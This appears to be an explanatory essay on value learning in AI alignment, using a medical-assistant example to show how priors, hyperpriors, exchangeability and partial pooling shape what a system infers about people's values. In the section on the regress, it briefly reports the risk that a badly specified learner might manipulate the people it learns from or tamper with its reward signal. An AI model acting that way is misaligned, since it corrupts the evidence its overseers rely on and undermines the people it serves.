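# Hyperpriors and meta-learning as ways to make an AI's assumptions about values revisable

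## Priors, update rules and an AI that learns what people value

Value learning is an approach to AI alignment in which a system infers what people want from evidence, such as their choices, words and feedback, instead of pursuing a goal that a programmer wrote down in advance. The system needs initial beliefs about what people might value and a procedure for changing those beliefs as evidence comes in. If these are wrong and nothing can correct them, the system may end up with the wrong values however much it observes. Hyperpriors and meta-learning are two proposed remedies. A hyperprior is a probability distribution over possible starting beliefs, which lets the system learn which of them to use. Meta-learning means training on many tasks to produce a learner, or a learning procedure, that does well on new tasks.

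A utility function, the usual way to write down what someone values, gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* gives the main reason for learning this function instead of writing it by hand: even small errors in a handwritten goal can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at using data to find the right hypothesis among a vast number of candidates. LessWrong's *Value learning* describes an early proposal from 2011, in which Daniel Dewey suggested giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, instead of a single function supplied up front. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes a similar agent that holds a probability distribution over values and updates it when new information arrives.

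### A worked example

An assistant that helps someone plan their medical care has to learn whether that person puts comfort or length of life first. Before it has seen the person do anything, it might give comfort a probability of 0.62 and long life 0.38. These two numbers are its prior, the probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before it sees the evidence in question. This is a value prior because the hypotheses are about what somebody values. The numbers add up to 1 because the assistant assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses is true.

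Now the person accepts a gruelling treatment that will probably add some years to their life. How much should this move the assistant? That depends on how probable the choice would be under each hypothesis, a quantity that statisticians call the likelihood. Suppose that someone who puts comfort first would accept the treatment with probability 0.3, and someone who puts long life first with probability 0.6. (These two don't have to add up to 1, since they describe different kinds of people.)

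An update rule is a procedure that turns old beliefs and new evidence into new beliefs. The standard one, Bayes' rule, multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the choice | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort first | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.186 ÷ 0.414 ≈ 0.45 |
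| Long life first | 0.38 | 0.6 | 0.228 | 0.228 ÷ 0.414 ≈ 0.55 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.414 | 1 |

The total of 0.414 is the probability that the assistant gave, beforehand, to seeing this choice at all. In symbols, for hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ and evidence E, the rule is

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) · P(Hᵢ) ÷ [P(E | H₁) · P(H₁) + … + P(E | Hₙ) · P(Hₙ)]

where P(E | H) means the probability of E if H is true.

The same update is quicker to calculate as a ratio. The assistant first thought comfort was about 1.63 times as probable as long life. The choice was half as probable under comfort as under long life, so the ratio halved to about 0.82. The new probabilities become the prior for the assistant's next observation. If the person makes another choice with the same likelihoods, the probability of comfort drops to 0.29, and after a third it drops to 0.17.

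A change of this size can alter what the assistant recommends. Suppose it must recommend either care at home or a further round of treatment. Care at home has utility 10 if the person puts comfort first and 2 if they put long life first, while more treatment has utility 3 and 9 respectively. The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the hypotheses. Under the original prior, care at home has the higher expected utility, at 6.96 compared with 5.28 for more treatment. After the single observation, the figures are 5.59 and 6.30, so more treatment becomes the better option.

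### What the designer fixed

The assistant learned from the person's acceptance of the treatment and changed its advice. That acceptance was its only evidence. The designer supplied everything else, including the list of hypotheses, their prior probabilities, and the model of human behaviour that produced 0.3 and 0.6.

The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses to which it gives some probability, and here it has two members, comfort and long life. If this person really cares about staying independent of their children, the assistant can't learn that, because it gives that hypothesis a probability of zero, and zero times any likelihood is still zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* likewise explains that surprising evidence predicted by a scientific theory should greatly raise confidence in the theory, unless that confidence was zero to begin with. More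 data won't help, because with enough of it the assistant will typically become very sure of whichever of its two hypotheses fits the person's behaviour less badly, even though both are wrong.

The designer also decides what form a hypothesis can take. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), several of the most common alignment methods assume that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that the utility functions in wide use leave out how some values serve others. A person might want a long life only to see a grandchild grow up, and a choice between "comfort" and "long life" doesn't capture that reason.

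The prior probabilities also affect the recommendation. If the designer had set the prior for comfort at 0.9 instead of 0.62, the same choice would have lowered it to 0.82, and the assistant would still be recommending care at home.

The likelihoods came from a human model, an assumption about how people's values give rise to their choices, words and feedback. The figures 0.3 and 0.6 are therefore guesses about people, but they look like facts about the evidence, which makes the assumption easy to overlook. If the designer had believed that patients accept this treatment mainly because it relieves pain, the two figures might have been reversed, and the same choice would have raised comfort to 0.77. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that accurate human models are still an open research topic after decades of work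 in cognitive science, neuroscience and behavioural economics.

A value learner meant to serve people better than they could serve themselves can't treat everything they do as correct. It needs some account of which actions were mistakes. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter suggested first asking people how they want their lives to go, then using the answers to choose which future lives to learn from. The essay's author replied that this still hard-codes a model of error, in which people may be mistaken in anything they do except what they say about how they want their lives to go. That assumption could be false too. For instance, people say they want to be free from manipulation, but some of them might have been better off hearing out an AI's arguments about what they care about.

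*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system in which all of these choices are visible. The system is an assistant that recommends flights and learns a user's preferences by Bayes' rule. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. For each feature, the user has one of five attitudes, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, and excluding the user who is indifferent to everything leaves a support of 624 hypotheses. The prior is uniform, so every hypothesis begins with probability 1/624. The human model is that users always pick the flight they like best, so the likelihood is 1 if a set of preferences fits the choice and 0 if it doesn't (ties aside).

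With simulated users who behaved this way, the assistant picked the right flight out of three 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It did substantially worse with 500 human participants, because their choices did not always match the preferences they had stated. Some of that drop was unavoidable because erratic choices are hard to predict, but the assistant's model of human behavior made it worse. If such a model gives a choice zero probability under the user's true preferences, one careless click on that choice permanently rules those preferences out. Qiu and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to imitate the assistant, and one of them did better than the assistant itself when simulated users chose wrongly between 10% and 60% of the time.

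Most AI systems today are language models. Nobody gives them an explicit list of hypotheses, but the same vocabulary still applies, though more loosely. When Qiu and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, what flights a new user would prefer, its answers favoured cheap, short and early ones. This was a prior acquired in training. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied one of the models fine-tuned to imitate the ideal assistant. From the activity of its middle layers, they could approximately recover the ideal assistant's beliefs before and after a round and, less clearly, the update between them. Starting assumptions are harder to find in such a model than in the medical example, and probably harder to correct.

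### Three meanings of "revisable"

People who want an AI's assumptions about values to be revisable may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that the probabilities can move. Bayes' rule delivers this, and the assistant's shift from 0.62 to 0.45 is an example.

They may mean that the update rule can change. Bayes' rule as used above treats the evidence as certain. Suppose instead that the assistant heard about the person's choice in a garbled phone message and is only 80% sure that they accepted the treatment. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, which averages the two possible conclusions, weighted by how likely each is. If the person accepted, comfort should have probability 0.45. If they refused, it should have probability 0.74, because refusal has probability 0.7 under comfort and 0.4 under long life. The average is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.74, or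 about 0.51, so comfort stays slightly ahead. The prior and the human model are the same as before, and only the rule is different. An assistant that runs on Bayes' rule will not switch to Jeffrey's because of anything it observes about the patient, so someone has to make the switch or build a further system that can.

Or they may mean that the list of hypotheses can grow. Suppose the designer notices the omission and adds "independence first" to the assistant's two hypotheses. The new hypothesis needs a probability, which must be taken from the probabilities of comfort and long life. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how large it should be, because the rule only redistributes probability among hypotheses already in the support.

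Under Bayes' rule, an assistant can therefore revise only the probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses about what people value, and it relies on its model of humans to do so. If that model is wrong, further evidence can make the assistant more confident in its mistake.

### The regress

The obvious response is to let the system learn these things too. Records of thousands of other patients could replace the designer's guess of 0.62, and the system could replace the guesses of 0.3 and 0.6 by studying how people with known priorities behave.

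In *Learning Normativity*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020) observes that a purely Bayesian system can learn without a trusted set of correct answers by updating on whatever data there is, but only if it starts with the right prior. Demski thinks learning the prior from humans might get a system 99% of the way to that prior, but not all the way, because people don't fully endorse their own reactions.

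Demski then orders the options by sophistication. In the simplest, a designer specifies the values directly. This fails because nobody knows exactly what to write, and a powerful optimiser would probably exploit the gap between what the designer wrote and what they meant. The designer can instead have the machine learn the values, but then someone must specify how it learns them. A mistake there might lead the machine to manipulate the people it learns from or tamper with its own reward signal. Even if it can do neither, a person's behaviour alone is not enough to determine their values. The designer can also have the machine learn how to learn values, for example by learning the right prior from humans, but someone must still specify what counts as success in that learning. Demski writes that each time we appear to gain something but are "stuck with a new specification problem at the meta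 level".

Suppose, for example, that the medical assistant takes its 0.62 from patient records. Someone has then decided which patients count as similar to this one, how far to trust the records, and what the assistant should believe before it reads them. The assistant also needs a human model to infer what those patients valued from what they chose, so it again relies on the guess behind 0.3 and 0.6, now applied to thousands of people. A designer could have the assistant learn these things as well, but would then face the same kind of decisions about how it learns them.

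Learning at higher levels may still be worthwhile. Demski believes that each level brings a real benefit because people can give useful, if imperfect, feedback there, and proposes learning at all the levels at once. A sceptic will reply that something at the top always stays fixed, and that if the assistant's conclusions depend on it as heavily as they used to depend on 0.62, the designer has only moved the guess to a place where it is harder to see. Does an assistant that learned its prior form better beliefs about what this patient values than one whose designer wrote the prior down?

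## Why a prior over priors is still one prior, and what it adds

Suppose the designer of the medical assistant can't settle on one prior. Prior A suits a clinic where nearly everyone puts comfort first, and gives comfort a probability of 0.9. Prior B suits a clinic where most people want to live as long as possible, and gives comfort 0.2. The designer doesn't know which sort of clinic will use the assistant but thinks A is somewhat more likely to fit, so gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4.

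Those last two numbers are the designer's hyperprior. Statisticians call a model with a hyperprior hierarchical. *Hierarchical priors*, a page in the user's guide to the statistical programming language Stan, advises modellers to put as much of what they know into a hyperprior as into any other prior. The assistant can now learn which prior fits its clinic, which it could not do when its designer wrote down 0.62. This can improve its beliefs about a patient only if it has seen other patients.

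### The collapse

Before any evidence, how probable is it that a patient puts comfort first? Either A is right and the patient puts comfort first, which has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, or B is right and the patient puts comfort first, which has probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The total is 0.62, the number the designer started with. In symbols, with U for a hypothesis about what the patient values and h for a candidate prior,

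P(U) = Σₕ P(U | h) · P(h)

where Σₕ means adding up over all the candidate priors. The result is the marginal prior, the single prior that comes from averaging the candidates, weighted by the hyperprior.

It might seem that the two-level assistant will at least respond differently to evidence, since it can move its trust from A to B. It does move its trust. When the patient accepts the gruelling treatment (probability 0.3 if they put comfort first and 0.6 if they put long life first), the calculation goes like this:

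| Prior | Hyperprior | Probability of acceptance | Product | New probability of the prior | Comfort under this prior, after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 | 0.198 | 0.478 | 0.818 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.216 | 0.522 | 0.111 |

The weight on prior A falls from 0.6 to 0.478, because A gave the choice a lower probability than B did. The assistant's belief in comfort is now 0.478 × 0.818 + 0.522 × 0.111 = 0.449. The one-level assistant, which starts from 0.62 and doesn't use A or B, gets the same result, 0.186 ÷ 0.414 = 0.449.

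The agreement is not a coincidence of these numbers. The two-level assistant calculates

P(U | E) = Σₕ P(h | E) · P(U | h, E)

and Bayes' rule turns the two factors into P(E | h) · P(h) ÷ P(E) and P(E | U) · P(U | h) ÷ P(E | h). The term P(E | h) appears once on top and once underneath, so it cancels. What remains is

P(U | E) = P(E | U) ÷ P(E) · Σₕ P(U | h) · P(h) = P(E | U) · P(U) ÷ P(E)

which is Bayes' rule applied to the marginal prior. The derivation needs one assumption, that the patient's choice depends on their values and not on anything further about which prior is right.

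More levels change nothing here. Say the designer is unsure about the hyperprior too, and gives equal probability to one that puts 0.8 on A and another that puts 0.4 on A. Averaging gives A 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the assistant is back where it was. The same step works for a tower of any finite height. Averaging out the top level leaves a tower with one level fewer and the same probabilities below, and repeating this eventually leaves a single prior. (A tower with infinitely many levels has no top to start from, so it needs separate treatment.)

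Philosophers and computer scientists argued in the 1980s over what this means. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, which dates from that decade, Kyburg (2013) shows that marginals of joint probability distributions can always replace higher-order probabilities, whether the lower-order probabilities are degrees of belief or frequencies in the world. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013) goes further and concludes that probabilities of probabilities "have nothing to contribute to the analysis and representation of uncertainty".

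The hyperprior doesn't help the patient who cares most about staying independent of their children. Priors A and B both give "independence first" a probability of zero, so its marginal probability is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0, and shifting trust between A and B can't change that. In general, the support of the marginal prior is the combined support of all the candidates with nonzero probability under the hyperprior. Independence can therefore get a nonzero probability only if the designer thinks to include a candidate that allows it. If the designer adds a prior C that gives independence 0.5, and gives C itself a probability of 0.01, then independence starts at 0.005 and can rise from there.

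### Several patients

Ruth and Omar are patients at the same clinic, and both use the assistant. It gives each of them a 0.62 probability of putting comfort first. Then it learns for certain that Ruth does. This was more likely under A than under B, so the probability of A rises from 0.6 to 0.54 ÷ 0.62 = 0.871. Before Omar has done anything, the probability that he puts comfort first also rises, to 0.871 × 0.9 + 0.129 × 0.2 = 0.81. If the designer had instead given every patient an independent probability of 0.62, Omar's would stay at 0.62 even if a thousand other patients turned out to put comfort first.

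This doesn't contradict the collapse. Averaging A and B still produces one prior, but it is now a joint prior, which gives a probability to each combination of what Ruth values and what Omar values:

| Ruth | Omar | With the hyperprior | With independent priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Comfort | 0.502 | 0.384 |
| Comfort | Long life | 0.118 | 0.236 |
| Long life | Comfort | 0.118 | 0.236 |
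| Long life | Long life | 0.262 | 0.144 |

Taken singly, Ruth and Omar have the same probabilities in both columns (0.502 + 0.118 = 0.62, and 0.384 + 0.236 = 0.62). The columns differ in how far the two patients go together. With the hyperprior, they share a priority with probability 0.764, against 0.529 with independent priors. For n patients the collapsed prior is

P(U₁, …, Uₙ) = Σₕ P(h) · P(U₁ | h) · … · P(Uₙ | h)

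and it generally cannot be split into separate priors for the separate patients. The derivation for a single patient went through because all the evidence came from that patient's own choices. Ruth's values are evidence about the clinic that reaches Omar by another route. An assistant that boiled A and B down to 0.62 for each patient and then threw them away would have lost that route.

In practice the assistant sees only what Ruth does. If all it knows is that she accepted the gruelling treatment, A falls to 0.478 and Omar's probability of putting comfort first falls from 0.62 to 0.53. But if the human model has the two likelihoods for that choice reversed, Omar's probability should have risen to 0.69. A hierarchy carries mistakes about how to read people from one person to the next, just as it carries good evidence.

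### What a designer assumes by using a hyperprior

Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, treats a hierarchy as an indirect way of assigning a prior. The designer wants a joint prior over many unknown quantities and reaches it through hyperparameters, the numbers that determine which lower-level prior applies. Assigning the joint prior directly can build in strong assumptions that the designer didn't intend. Brewer's example has 100 unknown positive quantities, each with an independent flat prior between 0 and 100. The average of 100 independent quantities varies little, so these priors imply that the average is almost certainly close to 50, with a standard deviation of only 2.89.

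The independent column in the table above has the same defect. If we extend it to 100 patients, the assistant is about 95% sure, before meeting any of them, that between 53 and 71 put comfort first. With the hyperprior, the assistant expects the number to be around 90 (with probability 0.6) or around 20 (with probability 0.4), which matches what the designer believed about the two sorts of clinic.

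Brewer then uses the principle of maximum entropy to work out what information a hierarchical prior contains. Under this principle, a modeller changes a starting distribution only as much as a stated constraint requires. If the constraint is an exact expected value for the average, the result is a standard family of distributions. Modellers seldom know an exact expected value, so they commonly put a hyperprior on it. Brewer proves that the resulting marginal prior is also a maximum-entropy distribution, but the constraint is now a whole probability distribution for the average instead of a single expected value. For Ruth and Omar, the designer has in effect assigned a probability of 0.502 to both putting comfort first, 0.236 to exactly one doing so and 0.262 to neither, and has split the 0.236 evenly between Ruth alone and Omar alone.

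### Exchangeability

That even spread is called exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the quantities stays the same however one shuffles their labels. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, explains it as the judgement that the labels carry no information. This judgement is substantive and sometimes wrong. In Bernardo's example of measuring responses to a drug, if the subjects received different doses and include men and women from different ethnic groups, nobody should treat all the measurements as exchangeable, though it may be reasonable to do so within each combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. A designer would have similar doubts about putting a thirty-year-old with a curable cancer and a ninety-year-old in a hospice under one hyperprior.

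De Finetti's theorem connects this judgement to hyperpriors. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) gives the version for quantities with two possible values. An infinite sequence of them is exchangeable if and only if its distribution is a mixture of independent and identically distributed sequences, and that mixture is unique. Suppose the clinic's assistant faces an endless line of patients whose order doesn't matter to it. Its beliefs must then be the same as if it thought some fixed share of patients put comfort first, treated each patient as an independent draw given that share, and had a probability distribution over the share, which is a hyperprior. A designer who judged the patients exchangeable and assigned one joint prior to them all would therefore have used a hyperprior, even if they had never heard of one.

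A hierarchy of priors amounts to a single joint prior, and the converse holds when the joint prior is over an infinite exchangeable sequence. Bernardo stresses that the theorem establishes only that a prior over the parameter exists, without specifying what it is.

It can also fail for short sequences. *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* (2014) points out that a finite exchangeable set of quantities may not be a mixture of independent draws. Suppose a nurse tells the assistant that exactly one of Ruth and Omar puts comfort first, but not which one. The two are exchangeable, with probability 0.5 for each arrangement. No hyperprior over the share of patients who put comfort first can produce this belief, because the share would have to be 0 to rule out both choosing comfort and 1 to rule out both choosing long life. The problem shrinks when the patients are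 a small part of a large exchangeable group, since their joint distribution is then approximately a mixture of independent draws.

The nurse's report makes Ruth and Omar likely to differ. The usual kind of hierarchy can't express that, because the covariance between two patients in such a mixture equals the variance of the unknown share, which is never negative. *Nonparametric priors with full-range borrowing of information* (2023) likewise associates the classical way of sharing information between groups with positive correlation, where data above the prior mean in one group raise the estimate for the other and data below the mean lower it. That assumption would be wrong for a married couple in which whoever is healthier wants to live long to look after the other.

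### Partial pooling

An assistant with several observations of each of many patients can use a hierarchical model to estimate each patient's values from both that patient's behaviour and what it knows about the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Estimating each patient separately would waste the information about the others, and treating all patients as the same would ignore individual differences.

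Bernardo gives the formula for normally distributed quantities. The best estimate for one patient is a weighted average of that patient's own mean and the overall mean, and the weight on the patient's own mean is

w = nσ₀² ÷ (nσ₀² + σ²)

where n is the number of observations of this patient, σ₀ is the standard deviation between patients, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one observation.

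Suppose the assistant is estimating how many extra months of life a gruelling treatment would have to offer before Omar accepted it. The average across the clinic is 10 months, and patients differ from one another with a standard deviation of 6. People answer such questions erratically, so each answer also has an error with a standard deviation of 12. Omar's first answer is 20. The weight on his own answers, w, is 36 ÷ (36 + 144) = 0.2, and the assistant's estimate for him is 12 months. If his answers still average 20 after four, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 15. After sixteen, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 18. The assistant starts by treating Omar as a typical patient and relies less on that assumption as he gives more answers.

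How quickly the assistant moves away from its prior depends on σ₀. If it believed that patients differ with a standard deviation of only 1 month, then after four answers w would be about 0.03 and its estimate for Omar would be 10.3. It would attribute nearly all of his unusual preference to noise. This is a serious kind of error for an AI that learns values, because it affects the people whose values are least like everyone else's.

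### Learning the general before the particular

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle in 1955 about a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. A single marble is little evidence on its own, yet it seems reasonable to conclude that every marble in this bag is black. A more general belief supports that conclusion, namely that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman called this belief an overhypothesis.

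Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a model that learns what bags of marbles tend to be like. Each bag has its own share of black marbles, and the prior over these shares has two hyperparameters. One measures how uniform in colour each bag tends to be, and the other gives the average mix of colours across the bags. A simple hyperprior covers both. After ten all-white bags, ten all-black bags and a single black marble from a new bag, the model predicts that 99% of the new bag is black. When Kemp and colleagues instead fixed the hyperparameters at their average values under the hyperprior, the prediction was 75%. It would be 75% even if the twenty earlier bags had all been mixed, because with fixed hyperparameters, data from one bag don't affect predictions about another.

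If the bags are patients and the marbles are their choices, the uniformity hyperparameter describes how consistently each patient favors one priority. Priors A and B concerned only how many patients put comfort first. A clinic's patients might be evenly divided between the two priorities while each sticks to the same one in every decision, in which case the assistant can learn a lot about Omar from a single decision. It can find out whether patients are this consistent by observing others, provided it sees more than one choice from each.

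Kemp and colleagues gave their model 64 marbles, and what it learned depended on how many bags they came from. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model was fairly sure about those bags but unsure about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about whether bags tend to be uniform, since a single marble can't show whether its bag is mixed. It learned the most from two marbles from each of 32 bags. When 22 of those pairs were mixed, five were all white and five were all black, it was more certain about the stack of bags as a whole than about any particular bag.

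This last result is counterintuitive because it means a learner can generalise before it has mastered particular cases. The cognitive scientists Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) call this effect the blessing of abstraction in *Learning a Theory of Causality*. Their simulated learner observed 50 systems of four variables each. It had to work out which variables influenced which others in each system, and which of 691 candidate theories described the general laws of cause and effect across all the systems. In most runs it identified the right theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the systems. By about 60 observations per system, it did as well on the individual systems as a learner with the correct theory built in. It learned faster when it was given more systems with fewer observations of each.

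The effect comes from the upper level drawing on evidence from every case at once, so it weakens when cases have little in common. Goodman and colleagues also made their learner's task easier. The correct theory, which generated the observations, was among the 691, and the learner could see features that marked which variables somebody had set from outside the system. Without those features, learning in the simulation was extremely slow.

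### When another level does better

A hyperprior helps only if the data used to learn the prior are good enough to improve on a guess. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati (2025), in *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, worked out exactly when it helps in a simple case.

Suppose each of d patients has an unknown number, and we take n noisy measurements of each number. We compare two estimators that pull each patient's average towards a centre and use the data to decide how strongly to pull. The shallower estimator fixes the centre at 0, while the deeper one puts a flat hyperprior on the centre and learns it from the data. The true numbers are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with the same correlation ρ between every two patients. We score each estimator by its squared error summed over all patients, averaged over the possible measurements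 and true numbers.

A positive correlation means that the patients in any one clinic tend to lie on the same side of 0, so the useful centre is that clinic's own, even though the shallower estimator's centre, 0, is the true mean. Ghosh and colleagues prove that there is exactly one threshold for ρ, above which the deeper estimator has the smaller error and below which the shallower one does. For large d the threshold is of the order of 1/d, so with a hundred patients even a slight correlation is enough to favour the deeper estimator. The threshold is this small because a centre learned from d unrelated patients has a squared error of about 1/d, and learning it helps only if the square of the shared shift is typically larger than that.

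When the patients are almost perfectly correlated, the deeper estimator's total error is about 3/n, however many patients there are. Using each patient's own average without pooling gives d/n. If n is very large, the choice of estimator hardly matters, because each patient's own data are sufficient.

The comparison favours the fixed prior in one respect. If the true mean had been 5, an estimator that pulled everyone towards 0 would have done worse, while one that finds its centre from the data would have done as well as before. The comparison also favours the hierarchy, because the score adds up everyone's errors, and an estimator can lower the total while doing worse for someone like Omar, who is far from the average. Ghosh and colleagues also mention that each new layer adds hyperparameters that the data may barely determine, which makes the results more sensitive to the priors on those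 hyperparameters and slows the computation.

### From "it is one prior" to "nothing was gained"

Sceptics argue that hyperpriors achieve nothing, because any finite hierarchy of priors is equivalent to a single prior that the designer could have written down instead.

The argument is correct for a single patient whom the assistant knows only through that patient's own choices, as long as the likelihoods stay the same. Everything the assistant will believe about that patient follows from the prior of 0.62. The designer is even slightly worse off, having to guess three numbers (0.9, 0.2 and 0.6) instead of one.

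With more patients, the argument rests on the wrong comparison. An assistant with a hyperprior has the same beliefs as one with the equivalent joint prior, but a designer who decides against a hyperprior doesn't usually write down that joint prior. They write down 0.62 for every patient, which is a different prior with different consequences. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2026) make much the same point in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, where they say that adding a hyperprior means using a different prior, which can convey more structured information.

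Writing the joint prior down directly would be impractical. For twenty patients with two possible priorities each, it has 2²⁰ entries, so the designer would need to choose 1,048,575 numbers (the last one follows because they add up to 1). Exchangeability cuts this to 20, one for each possible count of comfort-first patients except the last. The hierarchy with A and B needs three. Kemp and colleagues make the same point about their bags of marbles. A conventional model could have matched every prediction about the bags, but only with a prior that would look extremely complicated if written out. They produced that prior from simple distributions one level up. A hierarchy therefore makes it practical for a designer to express such priors, and this extends to more elaborate structures. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026), for instance, arranges its parameters to match the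 structure of the data, so that each series to be forecast shares a hyperprior with the series directly above it, and adds further layers of hyperpriors where the data have more levels.

The statistical gain is the increase from 0.62 to 0.81 for Omar, or from 75% to 99% for the new bag. The gain is real when the cases resemble each other, and Ghosh and colleagues' threshold measures how similar they must be. The joint prior would give the same gain because it contains the same dependence.

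The hierarchy also makes computation easier. With A and B, the assistant can sum up everything it has learned from earlier patients in one number, the current probability of A, and needs no table with a million entries. Larger hierarchies are harder to compute, so practitioners often use a shortcut called empirical Bayes, which picks the candidate prior that makes the data most probable and discards the others. Rizzelli and colleagues treat this as an approximation to a full Bayesian calculation and prove that, with enough data, it settles on the candidate that gives the true parameters the highest prior density. With little data it can go badly wrong. After one patient accepts the treatment, the shortcut would pick B, because B gives that acceptance a probability of 0.54 and A gives it only 0.33. It would then lower that patient's probability of comfort to 0.11, whereas the full calculation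 gives 0.45.

Even with these gains, the assistant still relies on fixed assumptions. Suppose 60% of the clinic's patients put comfort first. After learning the values of 100 patients, 60 of whom do, the assistant gives prior A a probability above 0.999, even though A is wrong, because A fits a little less badly than B. It then predicts that the next patient will put comfort first with probability 0.9. A hyperprior spread evenly over every share from 0 to 1 would fix this mistake, since the prediction after the same 100 patients would be 61/102, or about 0.6. But the designer has still decided that the patients are exchangeable, that comfort and long life are the only priorities, and that all shares are equally probable to begin with.

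Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that every hierarchical model takes as given the prior at the top and the process by which each level generates the one below. Their model's hypothesis space, meaning all the states of knowledge it could ever reach, doesn't grow as the model learns. They hope designers can keep adding levels until the assumptions at the top are so simple or so general that nobody objects to them.

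A top-level prior that looks harmless may still distort the results. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2004) examined data on coaching programmes for a school test in eight schools. The standard deviation between schools, the counterpart of σ₀ for the clinic, determines how much to pool and needs a prior of its own. With a flat prior, the data supported a range of values up to about 20 points. With a standard prior that statisticians had proposed as uninformative, the answer stayed between roughly 0.5 and 5 points because that prior had put most of its probability there. This pulled the schools' estimates closer together. When Gelman kept only three of the schools, the flat prior also failed, allowing unrealistically large differences. Gelman replaced it with a prior that falls off gradually beyond about 50 points, reasoning that the true figure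 was probably well below 100.

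## Whether the top level matters less as levels or data are added

When data can't correct a top-level prior, as with Gelman's three schools, a designer may want to keep adding levels above it. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage saw this regress as a reason not to add even one level. I. J. Good described and answered Savage's two complaints in a chapter of *Bayesian Statistics* (1980), edited by Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues. The first was that averaging turns second-order probabilities back into a single first-order one, and the second was that we have no reason to stop at the second order, so we could end up with a useless infinite hierarchy.

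Good didn't regard the averaging as an objection, because the extra levels were only meant to help people sharpen their probabilities. To avoid an infinite hierarchy, he would stop once another level no longer seemed worth working out. Stopping there would do little harm. Good held that "the higher the type the woollier the probabilities" (a type is a level), but that this matters less at higher levels, provided the calculations don't become too complicated.

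Good's evidence was that scientists agree fairly often, which they wouldn't if vague upper levels had much effect. This evidence is weak, since scientists may agree because they have a lot of data or because they all learned the same assumptions. A small calculation is a better test.

### A chain with two states

Suppose the designer of the medical assistant stacks many levels above the prior for a patient. Each level is in state A or B, and the state of the lowest level determines whether the assistant uses prior A (0.9 for comfort) or prior B (0.2). Each level has the same state as the one directly above it with probability 0.9. For example, a clinic might usually resemble its hospital group, which might usually resemble its region, and so on.

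If a level is in state A with probability p, the level below it is in state A with probability

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If one designer sets the top level to A and another sets it to B, their probabilities for A start at 1 and 0. Each step down multiplies the difference by 0.8, so after k steps it is 0.8ᵏ.

| Steps below the top | Probability of A if the top is A | Probability of A if the top is B | Difference |
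|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.446 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 |

Good is right so far. With twenty steps, the two designers' assistants assign almost the same probability to comfort, about 0.55, even though the designers disagreed completely about the top level.

But the 0.55 also depends on the link between levels, which the designer chose too. Suppose a level below an A is in state A with probability 0.9, as before, but a level below a B is in state B with probability only 0.7. The calculation for each step becomes 0.3 + 0.6p. The top level's influence now shrinks faster, leaving a difference of 0.08 after five steps, and the probability of A approaches 0.75 whatever the top was. Comfort then has a probability of 0.725. If we swap the 0.9 and the 0.7, the probability of A approaches 0.25 and comfort gets 0.375.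 With the utilities from the earlier example, the assistant would recommend care at home in one case and further treatment in the other, before the patient had done anything. So the designers still need to agree about the link, even though they no longer need to agree about the top.

Let a be the probability of A below an A, and b the probability of A below a B. Each step multiplies the difference the top level makes by a − b. If a − b lies strictly between −1 and 1, the probability of A approaches b ÷ (1 − a + b). With perfect copying, a is 1 and b is 0, so the difference never shrinks and the top level determines every level below it. If each level is always the opposite of the one above, the difference also stays the same size, but the answer flips with every level the designer adds.

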